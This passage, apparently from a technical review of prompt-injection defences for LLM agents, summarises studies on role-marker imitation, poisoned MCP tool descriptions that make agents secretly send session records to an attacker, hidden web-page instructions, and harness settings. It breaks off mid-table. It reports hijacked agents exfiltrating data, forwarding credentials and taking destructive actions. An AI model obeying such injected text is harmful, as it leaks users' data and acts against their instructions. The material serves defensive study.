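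For each prompt layout, three attacking models ran six searches each, for a total of 18. In each search, the model wrote an attack string and revised it over seven rounds. The same string had to work on every question, which is harder than attacking a single known question.

On the maths task, moving the answer from the user message into a simulated tool result usually increased attack success, the opposite of what the ranking would predict. Only Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, came close to the expected pattern, and not consistently. On the other two tasks, the effects were smaller and varied by model, and the simulated tool result did not reliably help any model. The researchers excluded an apparent improvement of over 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the scoring task because many of the replies were in the wrong format.

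Layout made a large difference for GPT-5.4 on the maths task. With the simulated tool result, the best quarter of the searches found strings that worked on at least 97% of questions. When the answer stayed in the user message and the system prompt warned the model not to trust it, at least three quarters of the searches found nothing that worked. Adding similar warnings to the simulated tool result lowered the success rate reached by the best quarter of searches only to 86%.

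The researchers suspect that training is the cause. Search results and program output are usually correct, so a model may learn to trust them even while it learns not to follow instructions in them. Many of the successful strings made false claims about the answer, and an instruction hierarchy only ranks whose instructions to follow, so it doesn't help a model judge claims. The bug-report assistant has the same problem when a reporter exaggerates a glitch, and putting the report in a lower-ranked message role would not help either.

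The evidence against simulated tool results is limited. The averages are uncertain because some searches found a strong attack and others found none. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the simulated tool result no longer made attacks more successful, though attacks on it still succeeded 27% of the time. The models were judging answers rather than running commands, and an agent might be more careful about an instruction to send a file than about a claim that an answer is right. The paper mentions an earlier experiment with the same arrangement in which attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 1% of the time. That experiment used a simple, fixed attack, so the difference may come from how hard the attacker tried.

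### Imitated role markers

Delimiters, provenance tags and message roles all depend on the model telling the software's markers apart from text that resembles them, and an attacker can write such text. As a partial remedy, developers can have their software delete exact copies of its markers from anything it retrieves and generate a new random delimiter for each request, so an attacker cannot know it in advance.

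These remedies do not address untrusted text that sounds like a trusted source. Ye and colleagues, whose probes showed models relying on how a passage sounds, also placed text in a user's style inside the markers for tool results. Across four models, it scored 76% to 88% on the probe for user text and under 20% on the probe for tool text. Relabelling affected text in the model's own style even less. Text that reads like a user's message may therefore register as one, whatever the template puts around it.

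*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) reports that average attack success on AgentDojo rose from 5.18% to 32.05% when injected text imitated role markers, and that defences relying on prompt wording were largely ineffective. An operator should therefore treat a marker as a hint to the model, not as a barrier like the fixed structure of a parameterized query.

Training can make the hint stronger. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to resist injection, has a separate input role for untrusted text, much like the data role that Estévez proposes. In INFUSE, this training cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Unlike a delimiter, this defense is available only to operators who can choose their model.

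### Position and length

Most of the benchmarks above use short texts, but Liu and colleagues built LongPIBench from documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It has 100 synthetic documents for each of four tasks: reviewing papers, screening résumés, reviewing code changes and summarising emails. The attacker's goals in these tasks are, respectively, a high score, a place on the shortlist, approval of the change and a link in the summary. The injected text is written as if it came from someone in authority.

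To test position, the researchers placed the same text near the front, middle or end of each document and used Llama 3.1 8B as the target. These are the attack success rates:

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Only code review shows a large effect. With 100 documents per task, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the email results may not differ, and the résumé attacks had no room to improve. The model also approved 13% of code changes without any attack, so some of the "successes" would have happened anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier legitimate instructions are less likely to override text that comes later in a long input. They did not test this explanation, and the positions differ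 in more than distance. In the email task, for instance, the middle position was inside an attachment.

If later text has more influence, the template could repeat the operator's instructions after the document. In LongPIBench this barely reduced average attack success, from 98% without a defence to 96%. In INFUSE, the most effective defence included a reminder, placed after every output, to ignore instructions in the text above it. That reminder is more specific than a repeated task, and the two experiments also used different models and attacks, so they don't settle whether a repeated instruction is worth adding.

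Newer models are still vulnerable to hostile text in long documents. Averaged over the four tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 98% against Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 8% and 10% without injected text.

Longer texts also weakened defences that work well on short ones. Liu and colleagues gave models only a paper's abstract, then the abstract with two sections, then the full paper. Attack success against Meta-SecAlign 8B rose from 0% to 2% to 78%. The 78% figure is uncertain because it equals the average over all four tasks, and the study elsewhere gives 100% for paper review alone, but the increase is large either way. Attack success against PromptLocate, a method that finds and removes injected passages, rose from 13% to 45%. With delimiters or repeated instructions, attack success was 90% or more at every length.

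Liu and colleagues do not know whether the extra text dilutes the model's training or position explains the change. Either way, a defence that passed its tests on short messages needs another test on documents as long as those the system will read. Operators can also shorten what the model reads. The bug-report assistant probably does not need an attached log of 20,000 tokens to choose between "crash" and "documentation", so the code that fetches the report could leave the log out.

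## Tool descriptions and tool wrappers

A tool adds its description and its output to the model's input. The description tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. The model reads the description before making any call because it needs it to choose a tool, and the text normally stays in the input for the rest of the session. The model reads the output only after a call. For the bug-report assistant, the description might be "Fetches one report by its number", and the output is the report itself. The tool wrapper can change both texts.

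### How outsiders write either text

An operator who builds every tool in-house writes every description, so an outsider can reach the model only through tool outputs. Many operators also connect tools that other people built, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The supplier provides these tools through an MCP server, a program that runs on the user's own machine or on the internet. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes the exchange between this server and the agent's software. The software requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a free-text description and a specification of its accepted arguments. The software puts this list in the model's input. When the model calls a tool, the software forwards the call to the server and adds the reply to the model's input.

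Whoever runs the server therefore controls both a tool's description and its output, while a stranger who files a bug report controls only part of one output. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the attack came from a bug report, and the server itself was not malicious. In tool poisoning, the attacker runs the server or has tampered with it, and puts instructions to the model in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the model has already read its description.

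A tool's description may also take priority over its output. *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use*, which reports experiments by the security vendor Zenity Labs on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, prints a system prompt that contains the tool definitions, because the model's standard template puts them there. An instruction hierarchy ranks tool results lowest, but a template like this one places a description written by an outsider alongside the operator's own instructions.

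### The same payload in both places

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo usually plant the attacker's text, or payload, in tool outputs, and researchers report the resulting attack success rate as a property of the model. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested whether the result holds when the payload is in a tool's description instead. They ran 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four environments, 52 combinations in all. Each agent had one extra tool under the attacker's control. They appended a byte-identical payload to either that tool's output or its description, and kept the user's task, the attacker's goal, the harness and the code that judged success the same.

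Averaged over all 52 combinations, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through outputs and 31.5% through descriptions, so the place seems to matter little. For individual models it mattered a great deal. These are averages over the four environments for five of the 13:

| Model | Payload in output | Payload in description | Risk missed by testing outputs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 65.8 points |
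| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 29.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | 5.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.3% | 1.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 0 points |

The last column depends on worst-surface risk, which is the higher of a model's two attack success rates. Sakib and colleagues take the higher rate in each environment and then average, so a model can have missed risk even if it is more vulnerable through outputs overall. Travel was the only environment where GPT-4o was more vulnerable through descriptions (51.4%) than through outputs (45.7%), and that difference adds 1.4 points to its average.

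A ranking inversion occurs when one model looks safer than another with the payload in one place and less safe with it in the other. For example, Gemini 3 Flash looks safer than GPT-4.1 when the payload is in outputs (8.8% against 54.9%) but less safe when it is in descriptions (74.6% against 6.8%). Of the 78 possible pairs among the thirteen models, 35 (44.9%) switched order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on outputs barely predicted its rank on descriptions. Within single environments, the share of pairs that switched ranged from 38.5% for travel to 57.7% for the workplace. Fewer pairs, 15 of the 78, switched when Sakib and colleagues compared the ranking on outputs with the ranking on worst-surface risk.

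Testing outputs alone underestimated worst-surface risk by 9.1 points on average, but the median underestimate was only 1.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average, which falls to 2.1 points without them. Output tests were therefore roughly right for most of these models but badly wrong for the two that had looked safest. Those two were the only models with attack success below 10% on outputs, and both exceeded 10% on descriptions. This is partly expected, since a model with a low rate on one surface has more room to do worse on the other.

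Sakib and colleagues tested whether the riskier place to attack a model could be predicted from one set of environments to another. They identified the riskier place for each model in three environments, then attacked that place in the fourth. The prediction was right in 76.9% of the 52 cases, but with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from 59.6% to 92.3%. Attack success averaged 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for testing outputs only and 46.5% for always attacking the place that turned out to be riskier. The interval for the gain over testing outputs only includes zero. Always choosing outputs would also have been right in more than half of the cases. The prediction did not carry over to models from a provider that the researchers had left out.

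The experiment shows that the payload's location matters, but not why. The agent sees a payload in a tool description from the start, but sees one in a tool output only if it calls the attacker's tool. GPT-5.4's rate of zero on outputs could therefore mean that it resisted the payloads or that it seldom saw them. Sakib and colleagues also used one main family of payloads, whereas a real attacker could write a different one for each location. Models differed even more in which attacker goals they carried out than in which location they were vulnerable to.

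### Defences that cover only outputs

The same researchers ran three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the banking environment, again with the payload in either place. The utility figures come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | Payload in output | Payload in description | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
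| Delimiters around tool outputs | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request substantially reduced attacks through outputs, but adding delimiters lowered the rate by only 0.7 points. Sakib and colleagues describe both reductions as substantial. For attacks through descriptions, the rate was about 3 points higher with each defence, which may be chance.

The gap probably follows from how the defences work. Delimiters and their accompanying warning cover only tool outputs, so a poisoned description sits outside the delimiters, among the operator's legitimate tool documentation. Repeating the user's request reinforces the task but does not flag a description that looks like guidance on doing that task properly.

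Before the agent starts, the tool filter selects the tools that the user's task seems to need and withholds the rest. If it withholds the attacker's tool, neither that tool's description nor its output can reach the agent. However, the agent completed only 27.1% of ordinary tasks, presumably because the filter also withheld tools that those tasks needed. An agent with so few tools may also be unable to carry out the attacker's goal, which would partly explain the 0% attack success rate.

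A general-purpose agent may receive any request, so a filter has to guess which tools each one needs. The bug-report assistant does the same job every time, so its developers can give it a fixed list of two tools and get most of the filter's protection without losing any utility.

### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned tool descriptions alongside real tools in *Log-To-Leak*. They connected four models to five MCP servers, including those for GitHub and PayPal, and added their own server. A tool description on the added server told the agent to finish the user's task and then send that server a record of the session, including the user's request and the data the real service had returned. The tools worked in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and server, and in those the agent sent the record in 62.64% to 100% of runs. In the other two, GPT-5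 never produced a valid call, so its 0% rate is not evidence of resistance.

In 16 of the 18 combinations, the attack changed the share of tasks that the agent completed by at most 6.63 points, so a user who judged the session by its answer would usually notice nothing. Hu and colleagues also got the attack to work in Cursor and Claude Desktop, though these were single demonstrations.

Existing defences helped little. For GPT-4o with the GitHub server, attack success was 62.64% without a defence and between 55% and 61% with each of three defences. One detector classified all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe. Another caught 91 of the 100 but also flagged 85.53% of harmless descriptions, so it barely distinguished the two. Hu and colleagues conclude that the software running the agent, not the model, should authorise extra calls of this kind.

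Attackers do not yet seem to use this method often. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned source code from 14,353 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026 for wording typical of poisoned descriptions and found none. Kraishan puts the upper limit on affected servers at 0.027%. That limit looks too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it covered. The same formula applied to 4,238 gives about 0.09%. Both limits cover only overt wording, since the scanner searches for fixed patterns and would miss disguised instructions.

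Padilla's figure for live servers is much higher. In July 2026 he ran automated tests on 414 internet-facing MCP servers and flagged 47 of them (11%) for tool poisoning. But his category also includes servers that accept a false tool definition from a stranger and servers that change their tool definitions during a session without notice, which could be an ordinary update. Suspicious wording alone scored too low to be reported, so probably few of the 47 had openly malicious descriptions.

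After even an ordinary update, the model may read a description nobody has reviewed. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry and found that 40.6% had changed details such as their description or destination while their identifiers stayed the same. Of the 8,900, 370 had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a user could not tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry does not record tool definitions, so it cannot show when one changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked the registry's descriptions of servers for 89 days, points out that nobody has measured how often reviewers would need to recheck the live tools.

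Kraishan recommends that the user's software record a server's host and package at first use and alert the user if either changes. A wrapper could do the same for tool descriptions by storing the approved text and refusing any changed text until someone has read it. This check doesn't have to recognise malicious wording, which the detectors failed to do.

Detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when poisoned descriptions are rare. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls and classifies each description as poisoned or harmless. About a third of the 1,440 descriptions in its dataset are malicious, but the share in the registry is far smaller. Suppose, hypothetically, that one description in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 descriptions, it would flag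 95 poisoned ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

### Page formats

A wrapper often has to convert a tool's output into something the model can use. For web pages, the choice of format affects how often injections work. Khodayari and colleagues searched the public web for planted instructions and tested 100 of the injections they found. They gave 13 models the page around each injection in four formats, asked for a summary each time, and checked all 5,200 responses by hand.

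| Format | What the model receives | Followed the injection | No usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | The words left after software removes the HTML tags | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's source, with tags, scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | A structured version of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the web server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

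About 70% of the injections in the whole study were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Site owners had also hidden many of the others, for instance by matching the text colour to the background. HTML and snapshots preserve some evidence that text was hidden or served another purpose. Conversion to plain text discards that evidence, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

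HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model, so their low rates partly reflect runs that failed before the model could obey an injection. Leaving those runs out raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below 3.9%. But small models failed most often, in 16.2% of runs across the four formats, and were also the most likely to obey, at 8.0% on plain text. The snapshot gives a fairer comparison because it rarely failed. The raw response is also the only format that includes headers, so an injection there could not have reached a model reading plain text.

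Even the highest rate amounts to about 50 of 1,300 runs, and the models only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse. The difference between formats is still useful to developers, because converting pages to plain text is easy and common and can make hidden instructions more effective.

A better converter would drop hidden content first and convert what remains. Khodayari and colleagues found 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements. When they loaded the pages in a browser in January 2026, 1,583 of these had disappeared and only 236 were visible to a person. A wrapper that keeps only visible text would remove most of the hidden injections. It would also lose some useful hidden text, such as descriptions of images, and it would not remove an instruction that an attacker writes openly in a bug report.

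### Packaging and truncation

The wrapper also determines how a tool's output is packaged. Zenity Labs ran 544 attacks on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded more often when a tool returned a single text field than when it returned several fields, such as a title and a web address. Moving the output into a separate tool-result message lowered average attack success for every tool. In that layout, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time with single-field outputs and 9.6% with multi-field outputs. Perhaps the extra fields make the text look more like a database record and less like a message.

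Zenity Labs does not claim that this holds for other models. Its result for the separate message also differs from the finding that simulated tool results made models that judged answers easier to fool in one task. Still, returning a bug report as a title, an author, a date and a body takes very little work, and an operator can test it in an afternoon.

Many wrappers truncate outputs above a certain length. This prevents the failures that Khodayari and colleagues saw with long pages, and it gives an attacker less space. It also removes legitimate content regardless of importance, and it leaves hostile text near the beginning in place.

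### Checking calls and narrowing tools

A wrapper can also check the arguments a model sends to a tool. The wrapper for the assistant's labelling tool could accept only labels from a fixed list, and only for the report the assistant is handling. It would reject any other call, whatever the model had read. Padilla's tests flagged 38 of the 414 live servers for passing arguments into commands or database queries without making them safe first, although an automated flag doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the fault.

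Developers could instead write the limits into the tool's description, but few do. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found security guidance in only 7.00% of tool descriptions and 1.83% of parameter descriptions. Such guidance may help a model avoid mistakes, but a hijacked model can ignore it, so important limits should be enforced in the wrapper's code.

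MCP also lets a server attach optional safety annotations to its tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or can delete it. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 servers at random and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked these annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set. The server's author fills them in, so a malicious author can mark a dangerous tool as harmless. An operator who wants to require approval only for risky calls therefore has to classify the tools independently.

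A wrapper protects most strongly by offering a narrower tool. A general tool that sends any request to the code-hosting site lets a hijacked assistant do whatever its access token allows. The developers could replace it with one tool that reads a public report and another that adds a label and a short reply. A malicious description or report could still cause a wrong label or a rude reply, but the assistant would have no tool for opening private files. This works only if every action goes through the wrapper. Padilla counted 687 tools on live servers that could run shell commands without access controls, and an agent with one of those tools can bypass the narrow ones.

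## The agent harness and its permissions

Narrow tools protect the bug-report assistant only if it has no other way to act. That depends on the harness, the software that runs the agent loop, which some papers call a scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are programming harnesses, and developers can run either one with different models.

Whoever sets up a harness makes several choices that affect what a malicious report can do. For the bug-report assistant, loose and strict settings might look like this:

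| Choice | Loose setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn limit | The agent continues until it declares the task finished | The harness stops it after a few calls |
| Memory | One long session handles every report | Each report starts a new session |
| Tools | A command line | One tool to read a public report, one to label it and reply |
| Approval | Every command runs at once | A person confirms any command outside a fixed list |
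| Sandboxing | Commands run on a developer's own machine | Commands run in an isolated container that holds only the public project |
| Network access | Any address | Only the code-hosting site |

The turn limit and the memory setting affect what the model reads, and so what it tries to do. Approval, sandboxing and network access take effect only after the model has decided to act. The list of tools affects both what the model tries to do and what happens after it decides to act. A comparison of harnesses can therefore give different results depending on whether it counts attempts or completed harm.

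### One model on three harnesses

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers, with access to their files, email and command line. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on it in 120 scenarios. These covered five professional settings (software, finance, healthcare, law and infrastructure operations) and three attack channels, with eight scenarios for each combination. The attacker's text arrived on a web page, in an email that seemed to come from a colleague, or in a skill file, which the agent reads as guidance for its work.

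Each scenario had a workspace of 50 to 60 files and a conversation of 64 turns. The agent spent the first 45 turns on ordinary work and normally encountered the hostile text in the next three. The user then asked for documents such as reports and email drafts, which gave the agent chances to include something it shouldn't. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action, for example by putting the attacker's value into a draft. The researchers ran each scenario three times and kept the majority outcome. They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other harnesses, the lightweight Nanobot and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw.

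| Harness | Model | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| OpenClaw | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| NemoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
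| Nanobot | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

For every model on OpenClaw, skill files were the most dangerous channel and web pages the least. Wei and colleagues attribute this to how much the agent trusts each source. That may be right, but they wrote and refined the attacks for each channel separately, so the ranking also reflects how good each set of attacks was. Sakib and colleagues avoided this problem by placing identical text in tool outputs and tool descriptions.

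Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate ranged from 40.0% on OpenClaw to 48.6% on Nanobot. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and harness together. The conclusion is plausible, but an 8.6-point gap is weak evidence for it. The standard error of a difference measures how much it would typically vary by chance. If the outcomes are independent and each harness ran 120 scenarios, it is

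√(0.400 × 0.600 / 120 + 0.486 × 0.514 / 120) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points.

The gap is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The 35-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw is almost six standard errors.

The other two harnesses, Nanobot and NemoClaw, also seem to have run fewer scenarios. With 40 scenarios per channel, 8 successes would give 20.0% and 9 would give 22.5%, so the reported 20.8% is impossible, but it matches 5 out of 24. Every figure for these two harnesses fits 24 scenarios per channel, or 72 in all, which makes the overall results 35 of 72 and 33 of 72. Yet the paper's total of 2,520 runs equals seven combinations of model and harness, each with 120 scenarios run three times. The paper does not explain the discrepancy or specify which scenarios ran on which harness.

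With 72 scenarios on Nanobot, the gap shrinks to about 1.2 standard errors. The choice of scenarios matters more. Three of the five professional settings have 24 scenarios per channel, so the 72 may come from only those three. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in infrastructure operations as in law, so if the researchers left law out, attack success would rise even if the harness had no effect. A fair comparison would use OpenClaw's results on the same 72 scenarios and count how many outcomes changed.

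The reported change in ranking is just as fragile. On Nanobot, email overtook skill files by 15 successes to 12.

Differences between models on specific harmful actions may be more useful to an operator than the overall rates. On OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, whereas GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant scenarios. But the benchmark has only 15 scenarios for each of these actions, so a model that never took the action in testing could still have a true rate of up to about 20%.

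### Replaying attacks that had worked

Nguyen and colleagues ran all of INFUSE on Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. They then replayed successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex CLI, which offer separate, structured tools, keeping the model, task and attack the same. The second column gives the share of all attacks in the same group that had succeeded on Mini-SWE-Agent.

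| Model and new harness | Success on Mini-SWE-Agent | Past successes replayed | Still worked | User's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Claude Code | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Code | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Codex CLI | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano, Codex CLI | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
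| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

Altogether, 102 of the 456 attacks (22.4%) still worked, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a reduction of roughly 78%. That overstates the new harnesses' effect, because the replay included only attacks that had already succeeded. If 100 attacks each have an even chance of working every time they are run, about 50 will succeed in the first round. If those 50 are rerun on the same harness, about 25 will succeed, and the attacks will appear to work half as often even though nothing has changed.

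The researchers set the models to choose their most likely output each time, which reduces such variation but, they note, doesn't guarantee identical results. Some of the original successes may also have been scoring errors. Human annotators checked a sample of runs and disagreed with about 30% of the benchmark judge model's "compromised" labels. Hard cases were overrepresented in the sample, so the error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

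Rerunning the 456 attacks on Mini-SWE-Agent would show how much of the reduction comes from selection. Nguyen and colleagues do not report this control. They did find that changing the route by which requests reached the model shifted attack success by only 2.5 points.

The replay rates are more informative next to the second column. An attack that worked once is presumably more likely to work elsewhere than one that failed, so the replay rate should be higher than the new harness's overall rate. GPT-4o-mini's overall rate on Claude Code is then probably below 18.9%, a real drop from 46.5% on Mini-SWE-Agent. However, GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in those runs, compared with 62.6% under attack across the full benchmark on Mini-SWE-Agent. The replayed tasks may have been harder, but a model that struggles to operate a harness will also struggle to carry out an attack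 in it.

The comparison is inconclusive for GPT-5.4, because the replay rate of 16.0% implies an overall rate below about 16%, and the rate on Mini-SWE-Agent was already 15.0%. The problem for Gemini 3 Flash is its baseline, which must come from runs outside the benchmark's main results. Those results include only 94 undefended runs for this model, fewer than the 98 past successes in the replay.

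### How a harness changes what the model reads

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 60,112 scored responses from six models, but it did not test injection. Its four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinion to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and through three simple harnesses. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls. The critic harness calls the model again to review the first answer. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

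The first results column gives the share of responses that counted as safe when the model answered directly, and the other columns give the change from that share in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
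| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Across all models, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But the effect of a harness varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

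Map-reduce probably lowered scores mainly by changing the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the parts rarely received the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five of the inputs at any later position before the answers were combined. Removing the options can itself change a question's score considerably. In a separate test, open-ended versions of the sycophancy questions scored 19.6 points higher than multiple-choice ones, although the two formats also used different scoring methods. Gringras therefore warns that part of the drop may reflect the measurement rather than the models' behaviour.

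Wei and colleagues say that their results confirm and extend this study. Both report that changing the harness can change a model's score, but a bias score is weak evidence of whether a model will obey an instruction in an email. A harness can also lose part of its input, which is more relevant to injection. Gringras replaced the benchmark's system prompt with the harness's own instructions in the calls that split the question and those that reviewed an answer. If a harness did the same with the bug-report assistant, the operator's ban on opening private files might never reach the call that reads the report. Nobody in these studies tested that, but an operator can check it by logging the full input to every call.

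### Turn limits

A turn limit caps how many times an agent can call a tool before the harness stops it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether this affects attacks, and whether it matters how early the agent meets the hostile text. The study used 20 small scenarios, such as looking up a meeting or summarising a file, each with a planned sequence of three tools. The hostile text appeared in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. GPT-4o-mini gave these results, with 20 runs for each position:

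| Position of hostile text | Never reached | Reached but not obeyed | Obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First call | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Second call | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Third call | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Fourth call | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth call | 19 | 1 | 0 |

Attack success fell from 60% to 20% between the first and second call, mainly because the agent often finished its task before reaching the second tool. Among runs that reached the text, the agent obeyed it 12 of 18 times at the first call and 4 of 7 at the second. These samples are too small to show whether an agent becomes more resistant as it works. The zeros at the fourth and fifth calls are even less informative, since no task needed more than three calls.

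Rashidi points out that 12 of the 18 successful attacks came through the first tool result, and suggests that cleaning only that result would stop 67% of them. The 67% figure depends on placing the attacks evenly across five positions in short tasks. A real attacker would not spread attacks evenly, and in a longer task the agent would read many more results.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the attacker's instructions in the same scenarios. In 9 of the 20 runs with the attack text at the first call, it used no tools, so the attack never reached it. In the other 11, it used at least one tool but did not do what the attacker wanted.

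Rashidi tested GPT-4o-mini with limits of three, five and seven turns. With the text at the first call, attacks succeeded 60%, 60% and 65% of the time, according to the paper's results table and discussion. An overview chart in the same paper contradicts this, giving 10%, 65% and 65% and presenting the limit of three as blocking attacks. The higher figure for that limit fits better with the discussion, which describes an attack under it that took only two steps, one to read the text and one to act on it.

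A turn limit low enough to stop a two-step attack would also stop most useful work. The bug-report assistant needs three calls to fetch a report, label it and post a reply. Stealing a private file also takes three calls, to fetch the report, open the file and post its contents. A turn limit can still cut off attacks that need many steps, and it caps the cost of an agent stuck in a loop.

A spending limit can also make a model look safer than it is. This happened in INFUSE with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed only 42.5% of the users' tasks under attack.

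Long sessions seem riskier, at least in one small test. When Wei and colleagues shortened the conversations in eight finance scenarios from 64 turns to 10, attack success fell from 77.5% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 95.0% to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. Wei and colleagues suggest that an agent with more context becomes more willing to follow instructions in sources it trusts. But shorter conversations also include fewer requests for documents, which gives the attack fewer chances to succeed. Whatever the cause, starting a new session for each bug report has little downside, since the assistant doesn't need to remember the previous one.

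### Restrictions enforced outside the model

A harness can also limit an agent without relying on the model to detect an attack. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. If the bug-report assistant runs in a container with only the public project inside, a hijacked model can't open private files because the container has none.

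A privilege policy checks each action before it runs. Progent, a system for writing such policies, permits only the tool calls that a rule allows. The bug-report assistant's policy might allow it to label the current report and reply under it. The policy must come from the operator's task and not from anything the agent has read, or an attacker could influence it.

CaMeL goes further by separating control from data. In such a system, one model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program, such as "fetch the newest report, choose a label for it, apply the label". A second, quarantined model reads the report but has no tools and can only return a value such as "crash". An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and refuses to pass values where the policy forbids it. The report can influence the choice of label, but it cannot add a step to the program.

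The main argument for all three restrictions is that they don't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the report doesn't help an attacker. They also keep working when the operator switches models. An assessor can check them with a script that tries each forbidden action directly, as *ceLLMate* does for browser agents.

Nguyen and colleagues tested simplified versions of Progent and CaMeL on Mini-SWE-Agent, with 200 pairs of attack and task for each setting.

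| Model | Attack success: none | CaMeL-style | Progent | Utility: none | CaMeL-style | Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
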